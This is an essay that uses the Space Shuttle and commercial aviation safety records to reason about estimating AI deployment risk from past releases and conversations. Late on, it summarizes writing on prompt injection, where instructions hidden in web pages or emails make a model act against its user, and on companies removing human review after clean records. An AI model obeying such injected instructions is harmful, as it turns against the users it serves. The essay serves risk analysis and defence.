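# Commercial aviation or the Space Shuttle: which safety record is the better guide to AI deployment

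## The shuttle, the airlines and what a reference class is for

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) safety often cite the history of flight. Commercial airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year and have very few fatal accidents. NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and on two of those flights the vehicle broke up, each time killing its crew of seven. Writers who want AI companies to copy what works tend to point to the airlines, while those who fear that the companies are convincing themselves they are safer than they are tend to point to the shuttle.

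Both groups want to answer a practical question about deployment, which means putting an AI model to use, whether by the public, by customers or inside the company that built it. If a developer's model has handled an enormous number of conversations without a disaster, how safe is the new model that will replace it next month? The old model's record must count as some evidence, but it is hard to say how much. Airlines rely on such records every day. The shuttle also had a record, of 24 missions without the loss of a crew, before Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986.

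### Models, releases and conversations

A model here is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. A version is one fixed state of that program. A developer makes a release when it makes a version available to users, or when it changes the instructions and filters around a version already in use. Products often keep the same name through several releases, so a person who has talked to one chatbot for a year may have talked to several different systems.

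A conversation runs from a user's first message to the last reply. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions. It can run code, edit a file or send a message, and one task may take hundreds of such steps. A trial is any single use in which the system could fail, such as a flight, a conversation or an agent's task.

If each conversation with an AI counts as a trial, trials accumulate very fast. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them had only one conversation a week, the year's total would be about 62 billion, some 1,600 times the number of flights the world's airlines made in 2025. Releases accumulate slowly, because a developer makes them by the handful or the dozen.

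### The two records

The airline figures come from the annual safety report that the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, released in March (IATA, 2026). *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI site by a former spacecraft test engineer, gives the shuttle's final tally. The shuttle's cost comes from Pielke (2011), an analysis by the science policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. and his colleague Radford Byerly.

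| | Space Shuttle, 1981–2011 | Airlines worldwide, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 135 | 38.7 million |
| Losses | 2 orbiters | 51 accidents, 8 of them fatal |
| Deaths on board | 14 | 394 |
| Accident rate | 1 loss per 67.5 flights | 1 accident per 759,646 flights |
| Fatal accident rate | 1 per 67.5 flights | 1 per 5.6 million flights (2021–2025) |
| Cost per flight | about $1.5 billion (2010 dollars) | varies with aircraft and route |

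At the 2025 pace, airlines start 135 flights in under two minutes. Per flight, the shuttle had fatal accidents about 83,000 times as often.

IATA counts a scraped tail that hurts nobody as an accident if the repair costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the dollar threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder events now enter the count. The fatal accident rate is the fairer comparison with the shuttle, and it has improved since 2012–2016, when it was one per 3.5 million flights. Deaths in any single year depend on a few events. Two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, account for over three quarters of the 2025 figure. IATA also excludes test flights, which is sensible for an airline body but makes its figures harder to compare with the shuttle's.

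The cost of a shuttle flight depends on which spending is counted. Pielke and Byerly divided more than $192 billion of spending since 1971 by the 131 flights made up to 2010, which gives about $1.5 billion a flight. Counting only the years from 1982 on, they got about $1.2 billion, as Space.com reported in *Total Cost of NASA's Space Shuttle Program*. The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World’s First Reusable Spacecraft* puts the figure at roughly $766 million by the end of the programme, overheads included. At any of these prices, nobody could have afforded enough flights to learn the failure rate by counting failures.

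### One flight, several rates

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate what a new case will do. Insurers use them, and so does anyone who checks how often a train runs late before booking a tight connection. Choosing one is difficult because every case belongs to many classes.

Take a passenger boarding a turboprop that belongs to an African airline outside IATA's membership. What is the chance of an accident? The IATA report supports at least five answers, all for 2025 and all per million flights:

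- 1.32, for airlines worldwide
- 3.09, for airlines that are not IATA members
- 4.08, for turboprops
- 7.86, for African carriers
- 14.96, for turboprops of African carriers

Each of the five classes contains this flight, and the highest rate is eleven times the lowest.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that an event can be classified in various ways and that its probability can change with the classification. Most philosophers had treated the problem as a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency in some series of cases. Hájek argues that versions of the rival theories also face it, including subjectivism, the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So an executive who says that the risk of a release is "a judgment call" and not a statistic still has to decide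 which past cases should inform that judgment.

Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem much of its modern form, advised taking the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is good advice, but its two aims conflict because narrower classes contain fewer cases. Turboprops of carriers from the Commonwealth of Independent States had no accidents in 2024. In 2025 their rate was 64.86 per million flights, by far the worst in IATA's table. That rate reflects four accidents in about 62,000 flights, and the five-year average is 24.05. For a single airline or aircraft, the count drops to one or zero, which is too few to estimate a rate. A wider class gives more reliable statistics, but its flights are less similar to the one in question.

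*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that when a system makes predictions about many individual cases at once, statistical tools can keep the problem small over the whole set of predictions, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. A developer with billions of conversations is well placed to use these tools for predictions about conversations. But next month's release is an individual case, so the tools cannot solve the problem when the developer wants to predict whether it will go badly.

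A hypothetical developer has made 20 releases, which together served 10 billion conversations. It withdrew one release after 100 million conversations because the model kept giving dangerous advice, and it knows of five conversations that ended in serious harm. The developer can truthfully report that 1 conversation in 2 billion led to serious harm, that 1 conversation in 100 took place on a faulty release, or that 1 release in 20 was faulty. The first figure is a reasonable place to start for a user about to have another conversation with an unchanged model. The last is a much better guide for a board deciding whether to ship a new model. But although the developer has an airline-sized record of conversations, that last figure rests on only 20 releases, which is fewer than the number of shuttle flights.

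The more a new AI model differs from the old one, the less the old model's conversations count as evidence about the new one. The sociologist John Downer attributes much of airliners' reliability to designers changing so little from one airliner to the next that the earlier record still applies.

### The outside view

A suitable reference class doesn't help people who ignore it. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes two ways to forecast. Someone taking the inside view works from details of the case, such as the plan, the obstacles and the remaining steps, while someone taking the outside view sets those details aside, picks a class of similar cases and looks at how they turned out.

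Their example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert had known this but had still given an estimate within the team's range. The team took another eight years to finish.

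The shuttle's budget was also forecast in two ways. NASA's leaders told the White House in 1972 that a flight would cost $7.7 million, a figure based on the savings they expected from technologies that did not yet exist. Pielke and Byerly instead used the programme's first eight years of costs and schedules to project the next twenty, and two decades later their projections had proved roughly accurate. "It was never like an airliner," Pielke told Space.com for *Total Cost of NASA's Space Shuttle Program*. The shuttle had flown about a tenth as often as its sponsors expected.

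That was a favourable case for the method, though, because Pielke and Byerly were forecasting the shuttle's future from its own past, with the same agency flying largely the same vehicle. Kahneman and Lovallo's advice can be applied only after someone has chosen a class, and for a new AI model most of the argument is about which class to choose.

### Rates and mechanisms

A reference class supplies a rate, while an analogy supplies a mechanism, an account of how things went wrong or right that might apply elsewhere. To apply a rate from old cases to a new one, we have to show that the new case resembles the old ones in whatever determines how often failures happen. A mechanism applies if the same causes are at work, however much the failure rates differ.

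One shuttle flight in 67.5 was fatal, but that rate does not tell us how often an AI conversation will kill someone. The shuttle's hazards are more relevant where they came from how the program was managed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into the second shuttle loss, describes how managers under schedule pressure in the early 1980s increasingly accepted parts that performed below specification, on the grounds that earlier flights had succeeded anyway. That could happen in any organization with deadlines and a run of luck.

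People who bring the two flight records into debates about AI are mostly interested in the mechanisms behind them. *Reflections on safety* treats the Challenger disaster as a warning to developers of general-purpose models about hurried schedules and half-understood systems. It repeats the physicist Richard Feynman's finding that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, proposes an AI counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group that American industry, labour and government bodies formed in 1997 to find hazards in shared data before they caused accidents. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* calls for licences, standard training and a confidential database of mistakes. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports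 Will Hunt's finding that aviation firms adopting AI start with less critical jobs, such as predictive maintenance and route planning, rather than flight control.

These writers disagree less than their choice of examples suggests. Higgins quotes a risk of less than 1 in 98 million that a passenger on a US airline will die, but he does not offer it as an estimate for AI. He compares today's AI industry to aviation's early and much deadlier years. His essay describes practices that AI lacks, and the Challenger essay describes what happened to an agency that lacked some of them. The comparison to aviation misleads when a listener takes the airline fatality rate as an estimate of AI's risk.

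### How NASA chose the wrong class

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, early concepts for the shuttle envisioned a vehicle as reliable and versatile as a commercial airliner. The economic case assumed 50 missions a year. Because NASA believed the shuttle would be far safer than any other spacecraft, it accepted a design with no crew escape system. It also used analytical models to certify the complete vehicle and flew no orbital test flights without a crew, a marked change from earlier American practice.

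Columbia, the first orbiter to reach space, made four flights in fifteen months. On the first it lost 16 of the tiles that protect it from the heat of re-entry and damaged 148 more. On the third it lost another 36 and fragments of 14 others. The fourth flight landed in California on 4 July 1982. At the landing site, Reagan (1982) said, "The test flights are over." From the next flight on, he said, the orbiters would be "fully operational, ready to provide economical and routine access to space."

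Henry Hartsfield, one of the two astronauts who had just landed, agreed from the same platform that the country now had a fully operational system. But the other, commander Ken Mattingly, privately told a colleague that "it will take a hundred flights before this thing is operational," according to AmericaSpace's *Doing Tab November* (2022).

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found two reasons for declaring the shuttle operational after four flights. Neither had any bearing on how often the shuttle would fail. The first was that NASA wanted the president to approve a space station, which would not move forward while the shuttle still counted as a development project. The second was that Ariane, the new European rocket, was competing to launch commercial satellites. NASA was offering to launch them for $42 million, less than a third of the real cost.

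The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the first shuttle loss, in 1986, traced how the label then shaped the planning. Under one early plan, the shuttle would fly every week; by 1985 NASA was projecting 24 missions a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, which already strained the system, and scheduled 15 for 1986. NASA had put off buying spare parts, which an airline keeps in stock. It held 65 percent of the parts it needed, and took 45 of Challenger's parts from other orbiters before Challenger's last flight. Its two simulators could train crews for at most 15 flights a year. Hartsfield later told the commission that the coming schedule would have left crews without the time they needed to train.

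Worst of all, the shuttle's faults were still emerging, and its flights came too close together for anyone to learn from them. NASA held the readiness review for Challenger's final mission while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. That shuttle returned with badly damaged brakes and erosion in the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Neither finding reached the formal review, and Challenger was destroyed when an O-ring seal in a booster joint failed.

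The obvious candidate for a better reference class is orbital rockets. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put their failure rate at between 2 and 5 percent, regardless of builder or design, and noted that early rockets had done far worse. At 50 flights a year, that rate means between one and two and a half failures annually, in a fleet that had four orbiters in 1985. Some of those failures might not have destroyed the orbiter, but nobody could have run a scheduled service with so many. Calculating this required no data from the shuttle itself. The shuttle's eventual loss rate was about 1.5 percent, a little below the range for orbital rockets.

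The shuttle was the first reusable spacecraft, the first with wings and the first piloted one with solid-fuel boosters, so NASA's engineers could reasonably have objected to grouping it with ordinary rockets. But that novelty was a reason to be less certain about its safety. If no earlier vehicle belonged in the shuttle's reference class, then in July 1982 that class contained only the shuttle's own four flights.

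The 1986 commission warned that "the word operational can mislead" and that managers may have forgotten they were still running a research and development programme. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board was still correcting a "widespread but erroneous perception" that the shuttle was comparable to civil or military air transport. "They are not comparable," it wrote, because spaceflight carried far higher inherent risks and people had far less experience of it. In its executive summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the board listed the "mischaracterization of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" among the organizational causes of the loss of Columbia.

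## What a run of successful flights proves

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That was evidence of its safety, and we can use simple statistics to estimate how strong that evidence was.

### The rule of three

Suppose every flight has the same chance, p, of ending in a loss. One flight then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n flights in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the harder it is to put a long clean run down to luck. By convention, the 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean run of n flights would have had only a 5% chance:

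(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For long runs the answer is very close to 3/n. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Doctors call this shortcut the rule of three. If 300 patients take a drug and none of them has a seizure, the upper limit on the seizure rate is 3 in 300, or 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use the rule when reporting series of operations with no deaths. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement for side effects that researchers looked for in a drug trial but did not see.

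The shortcut works only for runs longer than about 30, so the shuttle's run of 24 requires the full equation. It gives p = 11.7%, or one loss in every eight or nine flights. This is an upper limit, and the true rate could have been far lower, but the flights alone could not rule out a rate this high.

The Shuttle's first 24 flights, all successful, did little to settle the dispute inside NASA, where engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% on the engineers' figure and 99.98% on the managers', so the clean run favoured the managers only slightly. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was much more informative, because a loss was a thousand times as likely on the engineers' figure. To support the managers' figure by flying, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss,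 which would have taken over 33,000 years at the 1985 pace of nine a year.

The Shuttle's final record was 2 losses in 135 flights. The exact 95% interval for the loss rate runs from about 0.2% to 5.2%, or roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The engineers' figure falls inside this interval, while the managers' figure is about 1/180 of its lower limit. The interval assumes a fixed loss rate, but NASA later estimated in a retrospective study that the risk changed over the years.

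If n trials without a failure put the limit at 3/n, the next n trials could still bring three failures on average, however large n is. Suppose ChatGPT's users had 62 billion conversations in a year and none led to a catastrophe. The limit would be about 1 in 20 billion per conversation, but a second year of the same size could still bring three catastrophes on average. Adding users therefore lowers the limit on the risk of each conversation, but not the limit on the number of catastrophes to expect in a year like the last one.

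### Rates too low to test

Aviation's target for critical equipment is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from any given critical system, and each aircraft carries many of them.

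By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine running day and night. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the expected time to the first failure when testing a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It was more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Test budgets at the time rarely covered more than ten copies.

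Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and revises them with evidence. They considered an observer who starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance. If a system has run for T hours without failing, this observer should give it a probability of T/(T + t) of running for another t hours without failing. When t equals T, the probability is one half. After 24 successful shuttle flights, the observer would therefore give even odds that the next 24 would also succeed.

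An observer who starts with more confidence in a system will end with more. But in one example, an observer wants even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failing, and will test it for only a thousand. The test adds so little evidence that the observer has to believe in those odds almost from the start.

That makes the starting belief important. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should build what they already know into the calculation, because limits meant to be cautious can backfire when used in a later decision. In the shuttle's case, people knew a good deal about rockets. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the 1986 commission's report, says that Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought a failure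 rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100 but probably not 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

An optimistic starting estimate is a failure rate of 1 in 50 per flight, weighted as if it came from 50 earlier flights with one failure. Adding the 24 successful flights lowers the estimate to 1 in 74. If the old rockets deserve only the weight of 10 flights, the estimate is 1 in 170, and if they deserve the weight of 200, it is 1 in 56. No reasonable weight brings the estimate near 1 in 100,000.

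### What the rule takes for granted

The rule of three works only if the trials are alike, if they are independent, and if somebody notices the failures.

Before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, used data from earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F. It was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The 24 earlier flights, made in milder weather, were little evidence that the launch would be safe, because a booster joint worked worse in the cold.

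Trials are independent when the result of one does not change the odds of another. If inspectors check every booster with the same faulty gauge, 24 passes are not 24 independent pieces of evidence.

When a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Nobody can overlook the loss of a shuttle, but smaller failures are easier to miss, and NASA stopped collecting much of its data once it had certified a component. James Ehl, a NASA safety official, told IEEE Spectrum for *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that after 28 flights the agency did not have 28 times the data, only "maybe three or four tests" from the first development flights.

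A safety record also depends on what counts as a failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. By that definition, about two-thirds of the blade sets that had run for more than 1,375 seconds at full power in a fuel pump of the shuttle's main engines had failed. Feynman found that NASA had come to count only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had yet failed.

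All three assumptions fit AI conversations poorly. The conversations are not alike, because users ask for very different things and developers keep replacing the model. They are not independent, because every copy of a model shares its faults. And many failures go unnoticed. Someone who follows bad medical advice usually does so after the conversation ends, and the developer may never hear about it.

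### How NASA arrived at 1 in 100,000

The managers' figure came from studies, not from flying. IEEE Spectrum traces it to work that the government required before NASA could launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe with a plutonium power source. The first study, by the J. H. Wiggins Company, found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The committee overseeing the work decided that this history was out of date. It assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, then added an alternative figure of 1 in 10,000 to reflect improvements in design and manufacture.

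In 1983 Teledyne Energy Systems reexamined the rocket data for the Air Force and estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Two years later, an analysis by NASA's Johnson Space Center put a fracture in the booster's casing or joints, an accident much like the one that would destroy Challenger, in a category that a separate table equated with 1 in 100,000. Five weeks after the Challenger accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, was still using a target as an estimate when he told a House committee that the risk "would be 10 to the minus 5, and that is our design objective."

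NASA had some reason to distrust statistics. During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home was under 5%. NASA's administrator feared the damage if that number got out and disbanded the effort. Apollo then landed six crews. NASA also correctly argued in 1985 that verifying the shuttle's reliability by testing would take an impractical number of tests. But if there are too few flights to check a figure of 1 in 100,000, they cannot support it either. Feynman noticed that officials were inconsistent, since they declined to use the record of past rockets but readily cited the past success of flights with crews.

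After the accident, NASA commissioned another study for Galileo. The study, finished in December 1988, estimated the chance of losing a shuttle between launch and payload release at 1 in 78, give or take a factor of two. The shuttle's eventual record was one loss per 67.5 flights.

### Erosion as a safety factor

The designers of the booster joints expected no O-ring erosion, but after several flights engineers found burned rings and signs that hot gas had blown past them.

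On flight 51-C, the gas eroded the ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an earlier experiment, engineers had found that a ring failed only when they cut it a full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three."

Feynman objected that this was not what engineers mean by a safety factor. A bridge has a safety factor of three if it can bear three times its expected load without damage. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

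NASA modeled the erosion by fitting a curve to data without understanding the physical process. Some measurements were twice the predicted value, and an error of that size reduces a margin of three to one and a half. The heat-resistant putty in the joint added more uncertainty, because holes formed in it and affected the strength of the gas jet in ways nobody could predict.

Feynman compared relying on earlier flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The comparison slightly understates what the flights showed. A roulette player already knows the odds and learns nothing by surviving, whereas 24 flights without a loss did make the very highest loss rates unlikely. But a flight that came back with eroded O-rings was also evidence that the joint had not worked as designed, and in its reviews NASA kept using the crew's survival to excuse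 the erosion.

### Each anomaly becomes the next baseline

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has followed. According to Columbia Magazine, she expected to find misconduct, but she found in the documents behind the commission's report that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it.

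Diane Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes a cycle of five steps. A sign of danger appears, officials formally acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. If the shuttle comes back with somewhat worse damage, the cycle starts again, but the reviewers now compare the damage with what they accepted last time, when they should compare it with the original design.

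Suppose reviewers will accept damage up to 25% worse than the worst they have accepted before. No single decision looks reckless, but after ten rounds they could be accepting more than nine times the damage they started with, without ever having been asked to approve an increase that large.

The repairs made the problem worse by leading NASA to treat the O-rings as an acceptable risk. Engineers could inspect the rings only after a flight, so they would fix what they found and send the shuttle up again. Because it kept returning, the fixes seemed to work.

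Organizations are sometimes right to relax a standard. Some anomalies are harmless, and an organization that never accepted this would never fly anything. But people inside an organization find it hard to tell whether they have learned that a risk is small or just got used to a large one. Comparing each anomaly with the original standard helps, since it shows the total drift. Feynman went further, writing that surviving an earlier flight did not guarantee surviving the next unless engineers completely understood the problem. NASA had not met that condition, because it could not explain why some joints eroded and others did not.

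### Near misses that feel like successes

Misreading lucky escapes may not be unique to NASA. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organizations learn less readily from near misses than from obvious failures. Managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer, although the calculated risk may not have changed.

Dillon and Tinsley tested this with computer-based experiments. In the second, participants saw information about past failures. One group also read a paragraph about near misses, so the researchers could compare its decisions with those of a control group that had not read it.

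In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes and storms at oil rigs. They defined a near miss narrowly, as a good outcome that depended on chance. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) quotes their main finding that people who interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimate later dangers and make riskier decisions. Other kinds of near miss can have the opposite effect and prompt people to act.

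Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of wrecking a rig. A crew has a 73% chance of getting through three such storms unharmed, so most crews that face three will have a perfect record, even though their rigs are as vulnerable as before. A crew that stays on board for a fourth storm because the first three went well is making the mistake that Tinsley and colleagues describe.

These experiments support only part of the story about NASA, because participants made their choices on a screen, with no launch schedule to keep and no colleagues to object. The results do suggest that the misreading can begin in individual judgment, so an organization can make the same mistake without having bad managers.

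### When nobody has attacked yet

Rehberger, who writes about AI security, applied Vaughan's idea to AI companies in a December 2025 essay. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the core of the argument. Rehberger argues that companies treat a model's output as reliable, although models do not consistently follow instructions, especially under attack. They let that output trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax their guard or stop having people check the work. Rehberger writes that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

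The rule of three applies to failures that happen by accident at a steady rate, but attackers choose when to strike and can reuse a method that works. A year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody had enough to gain, and that can change as soon as the system has access to something valuable, such as a company's payments.

A clean record from a system with human checks also doesn't show that the system would be safe without them. Imagine an agent that makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 tasks, and a reviewer who catches 99% of those errors. Over 100,000 tasks the agent makes about ten dangerous errors, and the reviewer will probably catch them all. The company sees no harm, so it removes the reviewer. Over the next 100,000 tasks it should expect about ten harmful errors, even though the agent is no worse.

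Rehberger describes a mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs in companies. A company might reasonably drop a check on low-stakes work, such as sorting meeting notes, where errors are easy to correct. His warning applies most strongly when a company justifies giving an agent more authority on the grounds that nothing has gone wrong so far.

### Do many cheap trials help?

NASA could not afford many flights, but AI developers can run trials at very little cost. Feynman's reasoning suggests the extra trials should help. He wrote that if the real failure rate is not tiny, a reasonable number of flights will show troubles and near failures. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses has about a 0.24% chance of showing up in 24 trials, but it should appear about 100 times in a million.

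Butler and Finelli thought testing was hopeless for flight-control software, but they allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and can be tested quickly. Their flight-control example receives ten inputs a second and would need more than a million years of testing. If a system received one input a day and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, testing to the same reliability target would take 1.3 years. At one input a month, it would take 16 days. Chatbots look more like the exception, since a developer can run huge numbers of separate test conversations at once.

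Testing also lets developers fix the faults they find. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article describes a command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold over that period while reliability improved less than fourfold, because common faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare and take longer to find. Bishop, a software safety researcher at City University, London, is more optimistic and argues that developers can claim more safety than testing alone supports if they correct faults found in use and outside safeguards prevent failures from becoming accidents.

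The first objection concerns checking the answers. Anyone can see whether a shuttle has landed, but a test conversation counts as a success only if a person or program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and that doubts about the testing equipment, including the part that judges whether an answer is right, had therefore become more important.

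If the checks catch only a fraction d of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(nd). After a million clean conversations, the limit is 3 in a million if the checks catch every failure, but 3 in 1,000 if they catch one failure in a thousand. If nobody knows what fraction they catch, the clean record sets no useful limit.

Changing the software also weakens the old record. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure from it. When a developer replaces a whole model, this applies to every failure the new model could introduce. The remaining evidence is the developer's history of good releases. For an observer with no other information, Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a method that has succeeded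 in all n attempts has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding again. After ten good releases, the next one therefore has a 1 in 12 chance of going wrong, regardless of how many conversations the ten served.

Cheap trials are therefore most useful against failures that are fairly common in ordinary use and easy to recognise. A developer who relies on them for other failures, such as those that depend on a determined attacker or are discovered months later, may just collect more false successes. When trials do reveal a fault, people still have to treat it as one. More flights would have given NASA more eroded O-rings to examine, but it already had enough to know that the joint was not working as designed.

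## Why airliners learned from service and the shuttle learned from disasters

Airlines cannot prove safety through testing either, because nobody can run a flight-control system for the billions of hours needed to show that it fails less than once per billion hours. Yet regulators use such figures to approve new airliners before they carry passengers, and the figures mostly turn out to be right. Downer (2017) tried to explain how in *The Aviation Paradox*. He was interested in nuclear power, whose advocates argue that people who can build safe jetliners can build safe reactors.

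### Why the official figures should be wrong

Engineers usually learn how reliable something is by using it. An army, for example, counts how often its rifles fail and assumes that future conditions will be similar. But the FAA needs a figure for a new airliner before it enters service, so it tests the parts and combines the results in a model. If tests show that a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the aircraft carries two that fail independently, multiplying the probabilities gives a 1 in 100 million chance of losing both.

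Downer distrusts both the tests and the multiplication. To check that an engine can survive a bird strike, the FAA runs it at full power and fires dead birds into it from a cannon. The birds have to be freshly killed because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which species to use, how many birds, and how fast they should travel. Each choice is a judgment about which features of a real flock matter, and nobody can prove that the list is complete. The multiplication is also doubtful because a flock can hit two engines at once.

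Downer agrees with an objection he takes from the historians of technology Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant, that engineers want things that work and, despite all these doubts, most things do. But he thinks a claim of one failure in a billion hours is different because it is close to a claim of certainty, and small doubts can ruin it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysts have missed a shared weakness that makes both parts fail together on 1 flight in 10,000. That doubt raises the chance of losing both from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 9 million.

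The airlines' record supports the official figures, although by this reasoning they should often be badly wrong. Downer cites a calculation that someone taking a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash.

### What regulators rely on instead

Downer concludes that the FAA judges airliners' reliability correctly, but by a different method from the one in its paperwork. In practice, it looks at how earlier airliners have performed in service, satisfies itself that the proposed changes won't make things worse, and expects the new aircraft to do about as well as the old ones.

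This works because new airliners differ little from earlier ones. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airframe for almost seventy years. Composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands electronically, promised lighter aircraft and lower fuel bills, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used them for decades. Downer calls this reluctance "design stability". Air forces accept aircraft that are far less reliable than airliners in return for better performance, so they end up testing new technology for the airlines.

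Design stability explains how regulators can predict an airliner's reliability. Downer attributes the reliability itself to the industry's habit of investigating its failures and making small, specific changes in response, which he calls recursive practice, a term he takes from Constant. In the early 1950s two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. Investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the rectangular windows and cracked the metal. Pressure tests on the ground had missed the problem because they did not reproduce real flight conditions closely enough. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Boeing collects lessons like this in *Design Objectives and Criteria*, a volume its engineers use when they plan a new aircraft.

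### Each condition needs the others

Some faults appear only in unusual combinations of circumstances, so engineers need a great deal of service experience to find them. For example, metal may crack early around one pattern of rivets if the factory made a particular mistake and the aircraft operates for years in damp, salty air. Nobody would think to test for that combination, but it will eventually occur in a large fleet.

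They also need a stable design, because what they learn about that rivet pattern is useless if the next aircraft doesn't have it. An industry with a stable design and millions of flights would know its accident rate very precisely, but it would get no safer if it never investigated its accidents. Downer makes the same distinction. He says service experience and design stability are enough to predict reliability, but improving it takes recursive practice.

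Nuclear power is short of all of them. The world had about 400 working reactors in 2011, of several types and generations, and builders had adapted even reactors of the same type to local conditions such as flood risk. After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts argued that people could learn little about reactors elsewhere from those designs. Downer replies that, if so, people can learn little from the accident-free years of other reactors either. In his 2024 book *Rational Accidents*, he extends the argument to deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems behind nuclear deterrence.

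### Concorde

Concorde is Downer's test case within aviation. It cruised at 1,354 mph, more than twice as fast as today's airliners, and that speed determined much of its design. The wings needed for that speed made the aircraft land at a steep angle, so it had unusual landing gear and a nose that moved to let the pilots see the runway. Friction with the air heated its skin, which required special alloys and strained them in new ways. It also cruised at an unprecedented altitude, so engineers had to rethink cabin pressure.

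Only 14 Concordes entered service, and the fleet flew from 1976 to 2003. It had no fatal accident for 24 years, until Air France Flight 4590 crashed on takeoff from Paris in July 2000. Concorde's designers had put more than one engine in a single housing, which regulations forbid on other airliners, and Downer says this contributed to the crash.

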